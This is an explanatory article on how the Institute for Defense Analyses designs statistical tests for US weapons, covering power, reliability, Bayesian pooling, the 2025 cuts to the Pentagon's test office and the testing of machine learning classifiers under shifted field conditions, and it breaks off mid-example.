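# How the Institute for Defense Analyses designs statistical tests, and how its methods extend to machine learning

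## IDA's role in US defense testing

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a private nonprofit corporation in Alexandria, Virginia, that does research for the US government, much of it on defense. Its statisticians have long helped the Pentagon decide which conditions to test new weapons under and how many trials are needed for meaningful results. These methods were developed for missiles, radars and vehicles. IDA is one of several organizations working on the newer question of whether they also suit machine learning systems, whose behavior can change sharply when the input changes slightly.

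IDA manages three federally funded research and development centers, through which a private organization does long-term analytical work for a government sponsor. One handles science policy, another handles communications and computing, and the third, the Systems and Analyses Center, handles weapons testing. The third center's primary sponsor is the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to *Institute for Defense Analyses*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. (The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and recent documents use either name.) Contracts fund the work. GovConWire, a trade news site, reported one worth up to $1.42 billion over five years, running to June 2029, for research and test support to the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies.

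Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test office") in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had gone to troops without proper testing. It oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A separate Pentagon office oversees developmental testing, which takes place at the engineering stage.

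### Two kinds of test, and a running example

While engineers are still building a system, they use developmental tests to find faults and to check the design against its specification. In operational tests, typical military users try the system under realistic conditions to see whether it is useful in combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points out that this requires more than meeting technical specifications. The military services run the operational tests. The test office approves their plans beforehand and writes its own evaluation afterwards.

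In a hypothetical example, a small drone's camera feeds images to a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a category, in this case "vehicle" or "no vehicle". In a developmental test, engineers might run the classifier on several thousand stored images to check that it finds 90 percent of the vehicles, as the contract requires. In the operational test, soldiers from an ordinary unit fly the drone and look for vehicles whose crews are trying to hide. The unit could fail this test even if the classifier passed the first one, for example because false alarms are so frequent that the soldiers stop looking at the screen.

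A response is an outcome that the tester measures. The responses here include whether the classifier finds a given vehicle and the time until the soldiers report it. A factor is a condition that might change the response and that the tester sets or records. Testers can set the drone's altitude and park the vehicles under trees or in the open, but they can only record the haze.

The operational space is the full set of conditions in which the system's users expect it to work. Even a crude version with three altitudes, two light levels, four kinds of terrain, and camouflage on or off has 48 combinations. With five vehicle types, it has 240. Few programs could pay for 240 flights, let alone several repeats of each.

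Reporting one overall average doesn't solve this problem. A classifier that finds 98 percent of vehicles in desert, farmland and town but only 66 percent in forest averages 90 percent if the four terrains count equally, so it passes despite its poor performance in forest. The test office (DOT&E) similarly describes adequate testing in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as testing that shows where a weapon performs well and where it falls short, so that the shortfalls can be fixed before the weapon is used in war.

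### How statistical test design became standard

Design of experiments is a standard statistical method for learning as much as possible from a limited number of trials. Testers choose in advance which conditions to vary, in which combinations and how often. Researchers in agriculture and industry had used the method for decades before it became routine in operational testing.

The turning point at the test office came in October 2010, when its director, J. Michael Gilmore, issued guidance on the services' test plans. Each plan was to state the goal of the test, a measurable response that mattered to the mission, the factors likely to affect that response, and a method for varying those factors. It was also to report statistical measures such as power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. Guidance from the office carries weight because the office can reject a plan, though it seldom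 does. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies. It rejected one test plan and one master plan, in both cases because the program lacked the resources to validate its simulations.

The office has maintained this position through changes of director and, so far, through the upheaval described below. Its March 2026 report still supports design of experiments as a way to get "maximum information from constrained resources".

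Asking for statistics in a test plan only helps if someone has the expertise to provide them. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that part of the office's job was to teach design to test pilots and their Army and Navy counterparts, including how to choose a sample of flight tests within budget. The magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* also reported that the office spent much of its money on outside experts at IDA and elsewhere.

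### The Test Science group

At IDA, this work centered on the Test Science group in the Operational Evaluation Division. Laura Freeman, a statistician, built up the group while she was an assistant director of the division, bringing in psychologists and engineers as well as statisticians. She later moved to Virginia Tech, where her work on testing AI belongs to the same tradition but is not IDA's.

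The group shares papers, briefings, courses and software on a public website, the Test Science Research Document Library. One course teaches testers design of experiments, from choosing a response variable to working out how much data they need. A free package for the statistical language R, called skpr, generates test designs and lets the user rule out impossible combinations first. Four web apps analyze common kinds of test data, such as times to failure, hits and misses, and survey answers. The surveys reflect the influence of the group's psychologists. One scale measures how far people trust an automated system, and another, which IDA developed with the Army's testers, measures how well training prepared people. The library also includes a 2022 IDA briefing, co-written by Gilmore, on applying design of experiments to cyber tests.

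Machine learning appears in the library's later entries, the newest of which date from 2024. In a 2023 briefing, Brian Vickers and colleagues at IDA argued that testers of AI-enabled systems often concentrate on the accuracy of the algorithm and neglect the performance of the whole system. The drone's 90 percent score, for example, doesn't measure the unit's success in finding vehicles. They also warned that traditional operational testing can miss risks that are new with AI. A 2024 paper by Adam Miller and colleagues outlined an operational test for AI that merges and analyzes data, in which the accuracy of the AI's output is only one part of the evaluation.

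IDA also helps run an annual meeting, the Defense and Aerospace Test and Analysis Workshop, or DATAWorks. *DATAWorks 2018 Focuses on Rigorous Statistical Approaches* (Wojton, Pinelis and Freeman, 2018) reports that the 2018 workshop merged two earlier series, the Science of Test Workshop and the Conference on Applied Statistics in Defense, and that its organizers included IDA, NASA and the test office. The American Statistical Association's undated web page, *DATAWorks*, also lists the association's section on defense and national security as an organizer. The program includes case studies and tutorials where testers can learn methods.

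### The break of 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to cut its staff to 15 service members and 30 civilians, with at most one of the civilians a senior executive. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended contractor support within seven days. The office could ask for some of that support back after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

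Early figures for the size of the cut differ, partly because some reporters counted posts and others counted people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later counted 126 authorized civilian posts before the cut. Of those, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

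The order affected IDA within days. In early June, IDA's president, retired general Norton Schwartz, told staff that he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the test office, CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Schwartz wrote that IDA could not keep its current staffing without the money. A spokesman confirmed that leaders had decided to reduce the workforce, though they had not yet dismissed anyone.

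Hegseth justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found redundant functions, which the law did not require and which slowed the delivery of weapons. He wrote that cutting them would save more than $300 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the office's annual cost, which CBS News put at about $377 million. The Pentagon added that the change would return the office to its legal role as an overseer and place more trust in the military services.

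This view has some merit. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued the office's work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its scope had grown over the years, that it was burdensome, and that scaling it back "might make some sense". In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, a former senior defense official noted that the services still do the testing and thought equipment was unlikely to become less safe. The official would have been more worried if the memo had changed the standards for testing, which it did not.

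The critics' main concerns are independence and expertise. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, argued that a program's own managers and builders may not tell you whether you tested it properly, and that people who know how to test a complex weapon are not people "you can just grab off the street". Zacharias predicted outright failure. He and another former official also guessed that the real motive was to field projects such as the Golden Dome missile defense system quickly.

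GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had taken on more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The number of programs under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

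The fall in oversight was probably less severe than it looks. Some programs left the list because their testing was complete or because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The same article noted that GAO had identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting through testing. The people who testified about overload were the ones overloaded, so they know the work best but are hardly neutral. The test office rated 16 of 26 tests as adequate in fiscal 2025, about the usual share, but this is weak reassurance because eight months of that year came before the cuts and the ratings came from the same office that was cut.

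The most concrete damage was to the office's access to test data, which GAO found was disrupted for about two months by a work stoppage on a support contract. The contractor was IDA, which manages the Pentagon's raw test data, according to GAO findings quoted in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). At the time, the remaining staff were trying to cover for departed colleagues without the records. IDA's John Haman and Matthew Avery had observed in 2023 that the Pentagon had no generally recognized standards for handling test data. That lack of standards probably made it harder to cope with the loss of the people who ran the repository.

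By the end of July 2026, the test office had also taken its unclassified annual reports off its website. Warren and Norcross objected, as Terrill (2026) describes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon called the removal a security measure. POGO found that the files still opened by direct link in mid-August and posted copies.

### What has resumed

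IDA has resumed some of its work for the test office. The disruption to the data ended, and in June 2026 GAO described IDA's analysis and data management for the office in the present tense. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon should build its own data repository "rather than relying on" IDA's, which implies that the office still relies on it. It is unclear which analytical tasks restarted and with how many people.

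The IDA division that did the work still exists. In April, IDA's *Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division* (2026) announced a new head, a biochemist who had worked there since 2015 and had helped roll out the department's new testing manuals. The announcement mentions the division's sponsors but does not name them. According to a summary by the Office of Senator Warren, Section 904 of the 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the test office to do its job, including resources for contracts with research centers like IDA. Warren and Norcross say that the Pentagon is not meeting the requirement.

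IDA's support for the developmental test office dates from a 2009 law that re-established the post of director there, and Hegseth's memo did not change that support. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still describes it as current on a page that uses the department's new name and so was written after the cuts. IDA advises on individual programs, develops test methods, helps write guidance, and works on simulation and cybersecurity. This may be the more important connection for machine learning, since the developmental office issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in 2025. That year, two IDA researchers, Sara Jordan and David Sparrow, led a webinar on the subject and discussed how testers who get involved early can influence a model's design (IDA, 2025).

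The *Defense and Aerospace Test and Analysis Workshop* (DATAWorks) was also scheduled for April 21–23, 2026, at IDA's building. The announcement listed the test office, NASA, IDA and the statistical association's defense section as organizers. The association's undated page has almost the same sentence, so the test office's listing may be partly boilerplate, and the office's share of the work in 2026 could have been smaller than before.

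## Choosing test conditions and sample sizes

The tester starts with the question that the results have to answer, then picks a response, lists the factors and their levels, chooses a design, computes its power, runs the trials and fits a statistical model to the results. If the power is too low, the tester often goes back to look for a better response.

### The question, the response and the factors

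A tester could ask whether soldiers with the drone find at least 90 percent of vehicles on average, or under which conditions they find fewer. In DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), Gilmore complained that government and industry were both sizing tests for the overall average. That calculation depends only on the number of flights, so it gives the same power for 32 flights over four terrains as for 32 over desert alone. He wanted testers to compute the power to detect differences between conditions. He accepted sizing for the overall average only where testers cannot vary the conditions, or where the test must show that the system beats a threshold.

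The response should be continuous if possible, such as the minutes until soldiers report a vehicle. Continuous factors help too. *Statistical Power to Support Test Adequacy Decisions*, an IDA tutorial (Johnson, Freeman and Simpson, 2016), urges planners to replace "day, dusk, night" with a light level, and "car, tractor trailer" with a target size in square feet. Twenty runs spread over ten categories leave only two for each, but all twenty can contribute to one fitted line. The factors also have to vary independently. If every large target is far away and every small one is close, nobody can tell whether size or distance made the difference.

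### The design

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels. A design with three factors at two levels each has eight runs. Each factor is high in four runs and low in the other four, so every run helps to estimate all three effects.

A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the possible factor combinations, which suits early screening of many factors. With five two-level factors, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate the five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when camouflage works only in forest. But estimating those 15 effects and the overall average uses all 16 runs, leaving none for estimating random noise. Johnson and colleagues point out that power drops drastically as the number of estimated terms approaches the number of runs.

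Testing a factor at only two levels can show only a straight-line effect. Response surface designs add points in between so that the model can fit curved effects. Freeman (2014), in *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques*, compared seven designs, of 8 to 36 runs, for testing how easily mines would detect a cargo ship. The factors were the ship's speed, its distance from the mine, and whether a system that reduces its magnetic signature was on. She chose a 28-run response surface design, which repeats the combinations of extreme settings and adds intermediate ones.

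These standard layouts assume that every combination is possible. But range rules might forbid low flights over a town, and deleting those runs from a factorial design can make the effects of its factors hard to separate. An optimal design avoids this problem by choosing only from the runs that are possible. With IDA's skpr package, the tester states the model to fit, lists all candidate runs and removes the forbidden ones. The software then searches the remaining candidates for the set of a given size that scores best on a chosen mathematical criterion. D-optimal designs keep the estimates of the factor effects precise, while I-optimal designs minimize the average error of predictions across the operational space. The design is optimal only for the model the tester stated, so if the true response is curved but the model assumes a straight line, the chosen runs may not reveal the mistake.

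Split-plot designs handle factors that are slow or costly to change. If camouflage nets take hours to put up, the unit might leave them up all morning and vary the drone's altitude from flight to flight. The analysis then has to treat the morning as the unit of comparison for nets, because ten flights in one morning are not ten independent trials of the nets. Government experts helped a contractor to use such a design for vibration tests of a missile on the F-35 fighter, and the contractor's chief engineer estimated that the approach saved $15 million, according to Wojton, Avery and Simpson (2019), in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later*. (Space-filling designs, which spread points evenly over the operational space, mainly serve simulations.)

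### Power, and the price of hit-or-miss results

Power depends on the difference worth detecting, the noise between runs, the number of runs, and the significance level, which is the accepted risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist. Experts and managers choose the difference worth detecting. Testers have to estimate the noise from older systems, simulations, pilot runs, or judgment, so a power figure is always approximate.

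Suppose, in an example that is not IDA's, that the unit flies 16 times against vehicles in the open and 16 times against vehicles under trees, and measures a continuous response on each flight. Let σ be the standard deviation of the response across flights in the same conditions. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(1/16 + 1/16), or 0.354σ, so a true difference of one σ equals 2.83 standard errors. At 10 percent significance, the tester declares a difference when the observed one exceeds about 1.70 standard errors in either direction. If the true difference is one σ, the probability of declaring a difference, called the power, is about 0.87.

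Now suppose that the unit records only whether it found each vehicle, and that the true rates are 0.8 in the open and 0.6 under trees. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/16 + 0.6 × 0.4/16), or 0.158. The difference of 0.2 is only 1.26 standard errors, below the threshold of about 1.64. Power falls to about 0.35, so the test would miss the drop roughly two times in three. Restoring power to 0.87 would take about 154 flights.

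The comparison is somewhat unfair to hit-or-miss data, because the hit-or-miss test has to detect a smaller difference. If a "find" means that a normally distributed measurement cleared a threshold, a drop in the probability of a find from 0.8 to 0.6 corresponds to a shift of about 0.59σ in the measurement. A test that recorded the measurement itself on 32 flights would have a power of about 0.49 to detect that shift. Recording only hits and misses therefore lowers the power from about 0.49 to 0.35, and the smaller difference explains the rest of the drop in power.

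The same caution applies to the most striking example from Johnson and colleagues. They planned a test of an aircraft's jammer and towed decoy with three aircraft types, four countermeasure settings and six threats. Measuring how far the missile missed gave about the same power with 46 runs as recording only hit or miss would give with 720. But the 46-run plan was designed to detect a change of 20 feet, or 1.5 standard deviations, while a ten-point change around a 90 percent success rate is closer to 0.6 standard deviations by the same normal-curve reasoning. Their advice to prefer continuous responses, which they call "vastly more informative", still holds, but the usual reduction in runs is much smaller than sixteenfold.

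Some responses are unavoidably binary. For these, IDA's older method converted the two success rates into an approximate signal-to-noise ratio and used the ordinary power formulas. In a 2024 paper in the Test Science Research Document Library, Tyler Morgan-Wall and colleagues at IDA report that better software has reduced the need for this conversion. A computer can simulate thousands of tests with the assumed success rates, analyze each one, and count how often the analysis finds the effect.

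### Keeping the non-detections

Time to detect is a continuous response, but some flights end before the drone detects the vehicle. Dropping those flights makes the drone look faster than it is. IDA's analysts keep them as censored data, recording a ten-minute flight without a detection as a detection time of more than ten minutes.

In a made-up example, four flights find the vehicle after 2, 3, 4 and 6 minutes, and a fifth finds nothing in 10. Dropping the fifth flight gives an average detection time of 3.75 minutes, and counting it as a detection at 10 minutes gives 5. If the chance of detection per minute is constant, the censored estimate is total search time divided by the number of detections, 25/4, or 6.25 minutes. More general models account for non-detections through the likelihood, which measures how well candidate parameters explain the data. A detection at time t contributes the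 probability density at t, and a non-detection contributes the probability that detection would take longer than the flight.

In 2018, IDA's Benjamin Ashwell and colleagues applied the idea to live-fire naval gunnery, where the targets and ships maneuvered freely. They analyzed time to kill instead of hit or miss and kept the unfinished engagements in the data, which let them suggest changes to the Navy's tactics where other methods had been inadequate. The usual censored models, however, assume that every target would be killed, or every vehicle detected, given enough time. A classifier that never recognizes a certain camouflage pattern breaks this assumption, so the tester should also examine the non-detections individually.

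### Running the test and fitting the model

The crew flies the test conditions in random order where it can, so that analysts don't mistake its improvement with practice for an effect of altitude or light. Testers can also plan in stages. DOT&E's *STAT Guidance 3.0* calls for test strategies to include screening experiments, which identify the important factors, and sequential experimentation, in which early results shape later runs. For the AIM-9X air-to-air missile, operational testers used developmental simulations and flights with the missile still attached to the aircraft to find out which variables drove its performance. They then planned the live shots around those variables.

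Armor tests are sequential at a finer scale. To find the speed at which a projectile penetrates half the time, testers choose each shot's speed based on the earlier results, which concentrates shots where the outcome is uncertain. In other sequential tests, testers set a rule beforehand for when the evidence is strong enough to stop. Without such a rule, checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Rebecca Medlin and colleagues at IDA noted in 2022 that the Pentagon underuses sequential analysis, even though it began in military ballistics testing.

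The last step is to fit a model. With two factors x₁ and x₂, a simple model is y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂ + noise, where β₁₂ measures the interaction. The tester can use the model to estimate performance in untested combinations of factors. Gilmore considered models with pairwise interactions and curvature usually adequate for operational tests, because a few effects dominate most systems. He also warned that design of experiments offers no "magical" way to predict performance outside the tested region. For a learned system, even predictions between tested points are less reliable, because its behavior may not change smoothly.

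### Reliability when nothing fails

Reliability is the probability that a system works as intended for a stated time under stated conditions. Suppose that the requirement is a success probability R on each trial and that the tester sees n successes and no failures. If the true probability were only R, a run of n independent successes would have probability Rⁿ. To claim R with confidence C, the tester needs that probability to be at most 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ = 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

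n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R).

Demonstrating 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence takes 29 trials with no failures, since n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9) = 28.4. Allowing one failure raises the number to 46. The buyer needs fewer trials under the zero-failure plan, but the builder runs a high risk of failing the test with a good system. A system that is truly 95 percent reliable has only about a 23 percent chance of passing.

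Vehicle reliability tests are measured in miles instead of trials. If failures occur at a constant rate, T miles without a failure let testers conclude with confidence C that the mean distance between failures is at least T/−ln(1 − C), which is about T/3 at 95 percent confidence. A common rule of thumb calls for a test at least three times as long as the required mean time to failure. A test of three times that length supports the requirement at 95 percent confidence if there are no failures, but at only about 80 percent if there is one. Wojton and colleagues object that the rule's risks are high and that most people who use it have not consciously chosen them.

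### Borrowing data: the Stryker case

Operational tests are often too short for these rules, but a system may already have years of developmental data, which analysts can use through Bayesian analysis. The analyst specifies a prior distribution for how plausible each value of the reliability is before the test, then updates it with the results. The prior can draw on expert judgment or similar systems, as *Bayesian Reliability* (Wilson and Fronczyk, 2016) describes.

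The best-documented case is the Army's Stryker, a family of armored vehicles on a common chassis. Rebecca Dickinson, then at Virginia Tech, reanalyzed its 2003 tests with Freeman and others at IDA and North Carolina State University in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between "system aborts", failures that take a vehicle out of service. Across eight variants, the developmental test had 131 aborts in 192,793 miles, and the two-week operational test had 68 in 66,749 miles.

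The standard method treated each variant separately and used only its operational miles. The new model gave each variant its own typical distance to failure but assumed that the eight values came from a common distribution, so data from variants with many failures contributed to the estimates for those with few. One multiplier for all variants represented the change from developmental to operational conditions. The team chose vague priors, so the estimates depended mostly on the data. They estimated the multiplier at 0.83, a 17 percent loss of reliability when soldiers used the vehicles, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 1.26.

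| Variant | Operational miles | Aborts | Mean miles between aborts, operational data only (95% interval) | Combined Bayesian estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's vehicle | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525 to 335,495) | 2,664 (1,291 to 5,346) |
| Medical evacuation | 1,967 | 0 | none (at least 657) | 2,529 (751 to 7,245) |
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616 to 1,230) | 1,302 (864 to 1,960) |
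| Engineer squad | 3,771 | 13 | 290 (170 to 545) | 608 (344 to 1,043) |

The gain is clearest for the commander's vehicle. A mean of 8,494 miles was not believable, because no individual vehicle drove more than about 2,000 miles in the operational test and the developmental estimate was about 2,200. The medical vehicle had no developmental data and no aborts, so its estimate comes almost entirely from the other seven variants.

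A prior can make a weapon look better than it is if it draws on data from a different configuration or an easier phase of testing. IDA recommends that analysts model the difference between phases and check their assumptions rather than discard the earlier data, which would waste information. Wojton and colleagues tell testers to compare the venues, configurations, operators and conditions before pooling data, and to state their assumptions. Definitions of failure also have to match. When three companies competed to build the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, only one met its reliability goal at the operational test, and that company had scored its developmental failures by the operational test's criteria.

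The reply is sound up to a point, but the shared multiplier cannot represent a fall as large as the Stryker engineer vehicle's. That variant averaged 717 miles between aborts in developmental testing and 290 in operational testing, a fall of 60 percent. The combined estimate of 608 lies above the entire interval from the operational data. The combined model also raised the infantry carrier's estimate from below the 1,000-mile requirement to above it. Part of both increases probably comes from the model's different treatment of vehicles that had not failed when the test ended. Even so, a decision-maker should see both the operational-only and the combined estimates.

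A conclusion can even come from the prior rather than the data. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, analyzed an invented family of four vehicles over three test phases. The Bayesian analysis showed reliability growing in all four vehicles, while the traditional analysis showed growth in only two. Their model assumed, as they acknowledged, that repairs between phases would improve reliability, and they recommended checking how much the results depend on that assumption.

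### How much testing is enough?

A 1994 symposium of military analysts and testers took this question as its title. Wojton and colleagues reviewed the progress since then and concluded that no single approach can answer it. They rated progress as substantial in three of the symposium's nine areas: statistical methods, simulation, and the pooling of data. More than 7,300 students had taken the Pentagon's statistics courses since 2007. Progress on making the cost of testing visible was minimal, which matters because nobody can judge whether another run is worthwhile without knowing what it costs. Among newer problems, they also rated progress on AI and autonomous systems as minimal. The ratings are qualitative, and IDA helped develop many of the methods it was rating, so the low ratings deserve more weight than the high ones.

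*On scoping a test that addresses the wrong objective* (Johnson, Medlin and colleagues, 2019) describes planners who shrink a test by replacing a few factors that have many levels with more factors that have fewer levels. This raises the computed power, but the test no longer addresses the original question.

In the drone test, 32 flights over four terrains give each terrain eight flights, and the power to detect a one-σ difference between forest and any other terrain is about 0.62. A planner could instead describe the terrains with two factors, natural or worked land and open or cluttered ground. Each level of a factor then gets 16 flights, and the power to detect a one-σ difference between its two levels is 0.87. But "cluttered" averages the town, where the classifier finds 98 percent of vehicles, with the forest, where it finds 66 percent. A model with only the two main effects would predict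 74 percent for the forest and 106 percent for farmland, which is impossible.

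## Testing a machine learning component when field conditions are uncertain

If the drone's classifier finds 95 percent of vehicles from 200 meters up and 85 percent from 400, a model fitted to those results predicts about 90 percent from 300, an untested altitude, by assuming that performance changes gradually between test points. This assumption is reasonable for a radar because its echo weakens steadily with distance. There is no comparable reason to assume it for a learned classifier, whose answer can flip when the image changes too slightly for a person to notice. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this sensitivity as one of five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

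How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to predict. One flipped answer among a thousand images changes the find rate by a tenth of a percentage point, so an average over many ordinary images may still vary smoothly with altitude. Averaging does not help with predictions about a single image or the worst case. Even the average can drop suddenly if many images share a feature that confuses the classifier, such as a new paint scheme, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for such a feature.

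### What IDA's researchers concluded

In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) told testers that they can't rely solely on design of experiments for autonomous systems, because they don't know all the factors and can't assume smooth behavior between design points. He still matched the method to six of ten testing challenges, including the quality of training data, but not to changes in behavior after fielding.

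In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) doubted that random sampling would work either, because testers probably don't know how often each combination of inputs and missions will occur in use. They exempted simple systems such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold.

Uncertain field conditions are rarely a problem in tests of human operators. An 18-year-old who can walk on asphalt can almost certainly walk in sand and snow, because people have a general method of walking. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a tester needs evidence before assuming the same of a machine.

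The IDA researchers therefore want testers to find out what drives a system's decisions. In *T&E Contributions to Avoiding Unintended Behaviors in Autonomous Systems*, Porter and Wojton (2020) argue that nobody can validly infer how a system will behave in untested conditions without knowing the causes of its behavior, which can't be seen in a black box. Tate wants "the right behavior for the right reasons", since the reasons carry over to untested situations. His example is PilotNet, an NVIDIA neural network that steers a car. An analysis of the pixels that most influenced its steering showed that it made almost no use of the road surface and relied on features that mark where the road isn't.

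Suppose the drone's classifier has learned to find desert vehicles by their tracks. A high score on sand would then not predict a high score on paved roads. The tester could erase the tracks from some images, add tracks to empty scenes, and compare the classifier's answers. This is an ordinary designed experiment, but the tester chooses the factor, the presence of tracks, based on a guess about how the classifier works.

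Looking inside the model is harder. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, call the measurement of a system's internal states "cognitive instrumentation". They concede that a complete record of those states is usually too complex to understand, and that a small part of it usually explains too little. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, still ask whether testers can characterize a model's sensitivity to small changes, or its worst-case performance, well enough to certify it. The IDA argument is sound, but much of it depends on instruments that don't exist yet.

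Metamorphic testing takes less effort and doesn't require access to the model's internals. The tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter and checks whether the output stays the same. For example, brightening every stored image by 5 percent and counting the changed answers would reveal some of the classifier's brittleness, even if the tester didn't know which images contain vehicles. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) warn in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, a review from Virginia Tech, that passing such checks doesn't show that a model is free of faults. The quality of the checks also depends on how well the tester knows which changes shouldn't matter.

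### Listing the conditions and finding the gaps

IDA acknowledges in its public papers that field conditions may differ from test conditions, but it has published no worked method for handling this distribution shift. A tester can assemble one from standard statistics and the work Laura Freeman and her colleagues have done at Virginia Tech since she left IDA.

The tester first describes the expected field conditions as factors, using weather records, maps and the experience of the soldiers who will fly the drone. Every training and test image then gets a tag for each factor: terrain, light, altitude, camouflage and haze. The tags show which combinations of conditions the data contain.

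In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, a 2025 workshop paper from Virginia Tech, Lanus and Freeman measure a dataset's combinatorial coverage, the share of all possible combinations of a given number of feature values that appear in it. Their example has four animals and three two-valued features: hair or no hair, live birth or not, and ocean or woods. The features form three pairs, each with four possible combinations, which makes 12 possible pairs of values. The four animals include 10 of these, so the coverage is 0.83. Adding a platypus would supply one of the missing pairs, hair without live birth.

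The drone test's 48 combinations of altitude, light, terrain and camouflage contain only 44 pairs of values. Twelve well-chosen flights can cover every pair, but they can cover at most 48 of the 76 three-way combinations, so they might miss a failure that occurs only with camouflage, in forest, at dusk. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among six or fewer features trigger most failures in ordinary software. Learned models may not fail in the same way.

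The tester can also compare two datasets by counting the combinations in the field data that are absent from the training data. Lanus and Freeman report a case with aircraft in overhead images of California. A model trained on images from the south of the state did worse in the north, but one trained on northern images did not lose performance in the south. The northern images covered a larger share of the southern pairs than the southern images did of the northern pairs, by 10 percent. This result fits the theory, but it comes from only two regions, which could differ in ways that the tags don't record.

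Once the gaps are known, the tester collects images to fill them. In another experiment that Lanus and Freeman describe, retraining a model with a few target-region images chosen to fill gaps gave higher accuracy than adding the same number at random. The tester has to keep test images for the missing combinations out of the training set, or the test will measure how well the model memorized them.

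Not every gap matters, and including many irrelevant factors makes the coverage figure misleading. To find the important factors, the Virginia Tech researchers trained models from scratch, leaving one combination out of the training data each time, then compared performance on test images with and without that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both the share of aircraft found and the share of detections that were correct. Season affected only the share found, and the maximum angle of the satellite's view affected neither.

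A more basic weakness of coverage is that, in its simplest form, it counts one hazy forest image as much as a thousand. Lanus and Freeman say that preliminary work on counting frequencies exists but that more is needed. Another obstacle is that the contractor usually holds the training data. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), a team from Purdue, Virginia Tech and the test office, observe that many methods from machine learning research are inadequate for Pentagon programs because one organization develops the system and another tests it. Jordan and Sparrow advise testers to make sure the contract gives them access to data.

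### How much 200 images are worth

Suppose the classifier finds 180 of 200 vehicles, or 90 percent (this example is not IDA's). If the images are independent, a 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 85 to 93 percent.

But images from one flight share the same weather, light and camera settings, and perhaps the same vehicle. If the classifier misses one, it will probably miss others. Let n be the number of images, m the number per flight, and ρ the correlation between results within a flight. The effective number of independent images is

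n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 200 images from 20 flights and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 200/3.7, or about 54. The interval widens to roughly 0.79 to 0.96, so the test can't rule out that the classifier misses a fifth of the vehicles.

Taking more images on each flight adds little information. Two thousand images from the same 20 flights would be worth only about 65 independent images, while 200 images spread over 100 flights would be worth about 154. Because flights cost money and extra images are almost free, people will always be tempted to report the raw image count rather than the equivalent number of independent images.

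IDA has published guidance on analyzing such data. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Haman, Avery and Wojton, 2019) recommends models that include a separate random effect for each group, here each flight, to account for the correlation. Results from different drones may still be correlated, however, because they can share causes of failure. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes. For example, a camouflage pattern that defeats one drone could defeat the whole fleet on the same day.

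### False alarms when targets are rare

A single accuracy figure also does not distinguish missed vehicles from false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of images with vehicles that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of images without vehicles that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain vehicles, and it depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common vehicles are.

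Take a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 10,000 images.

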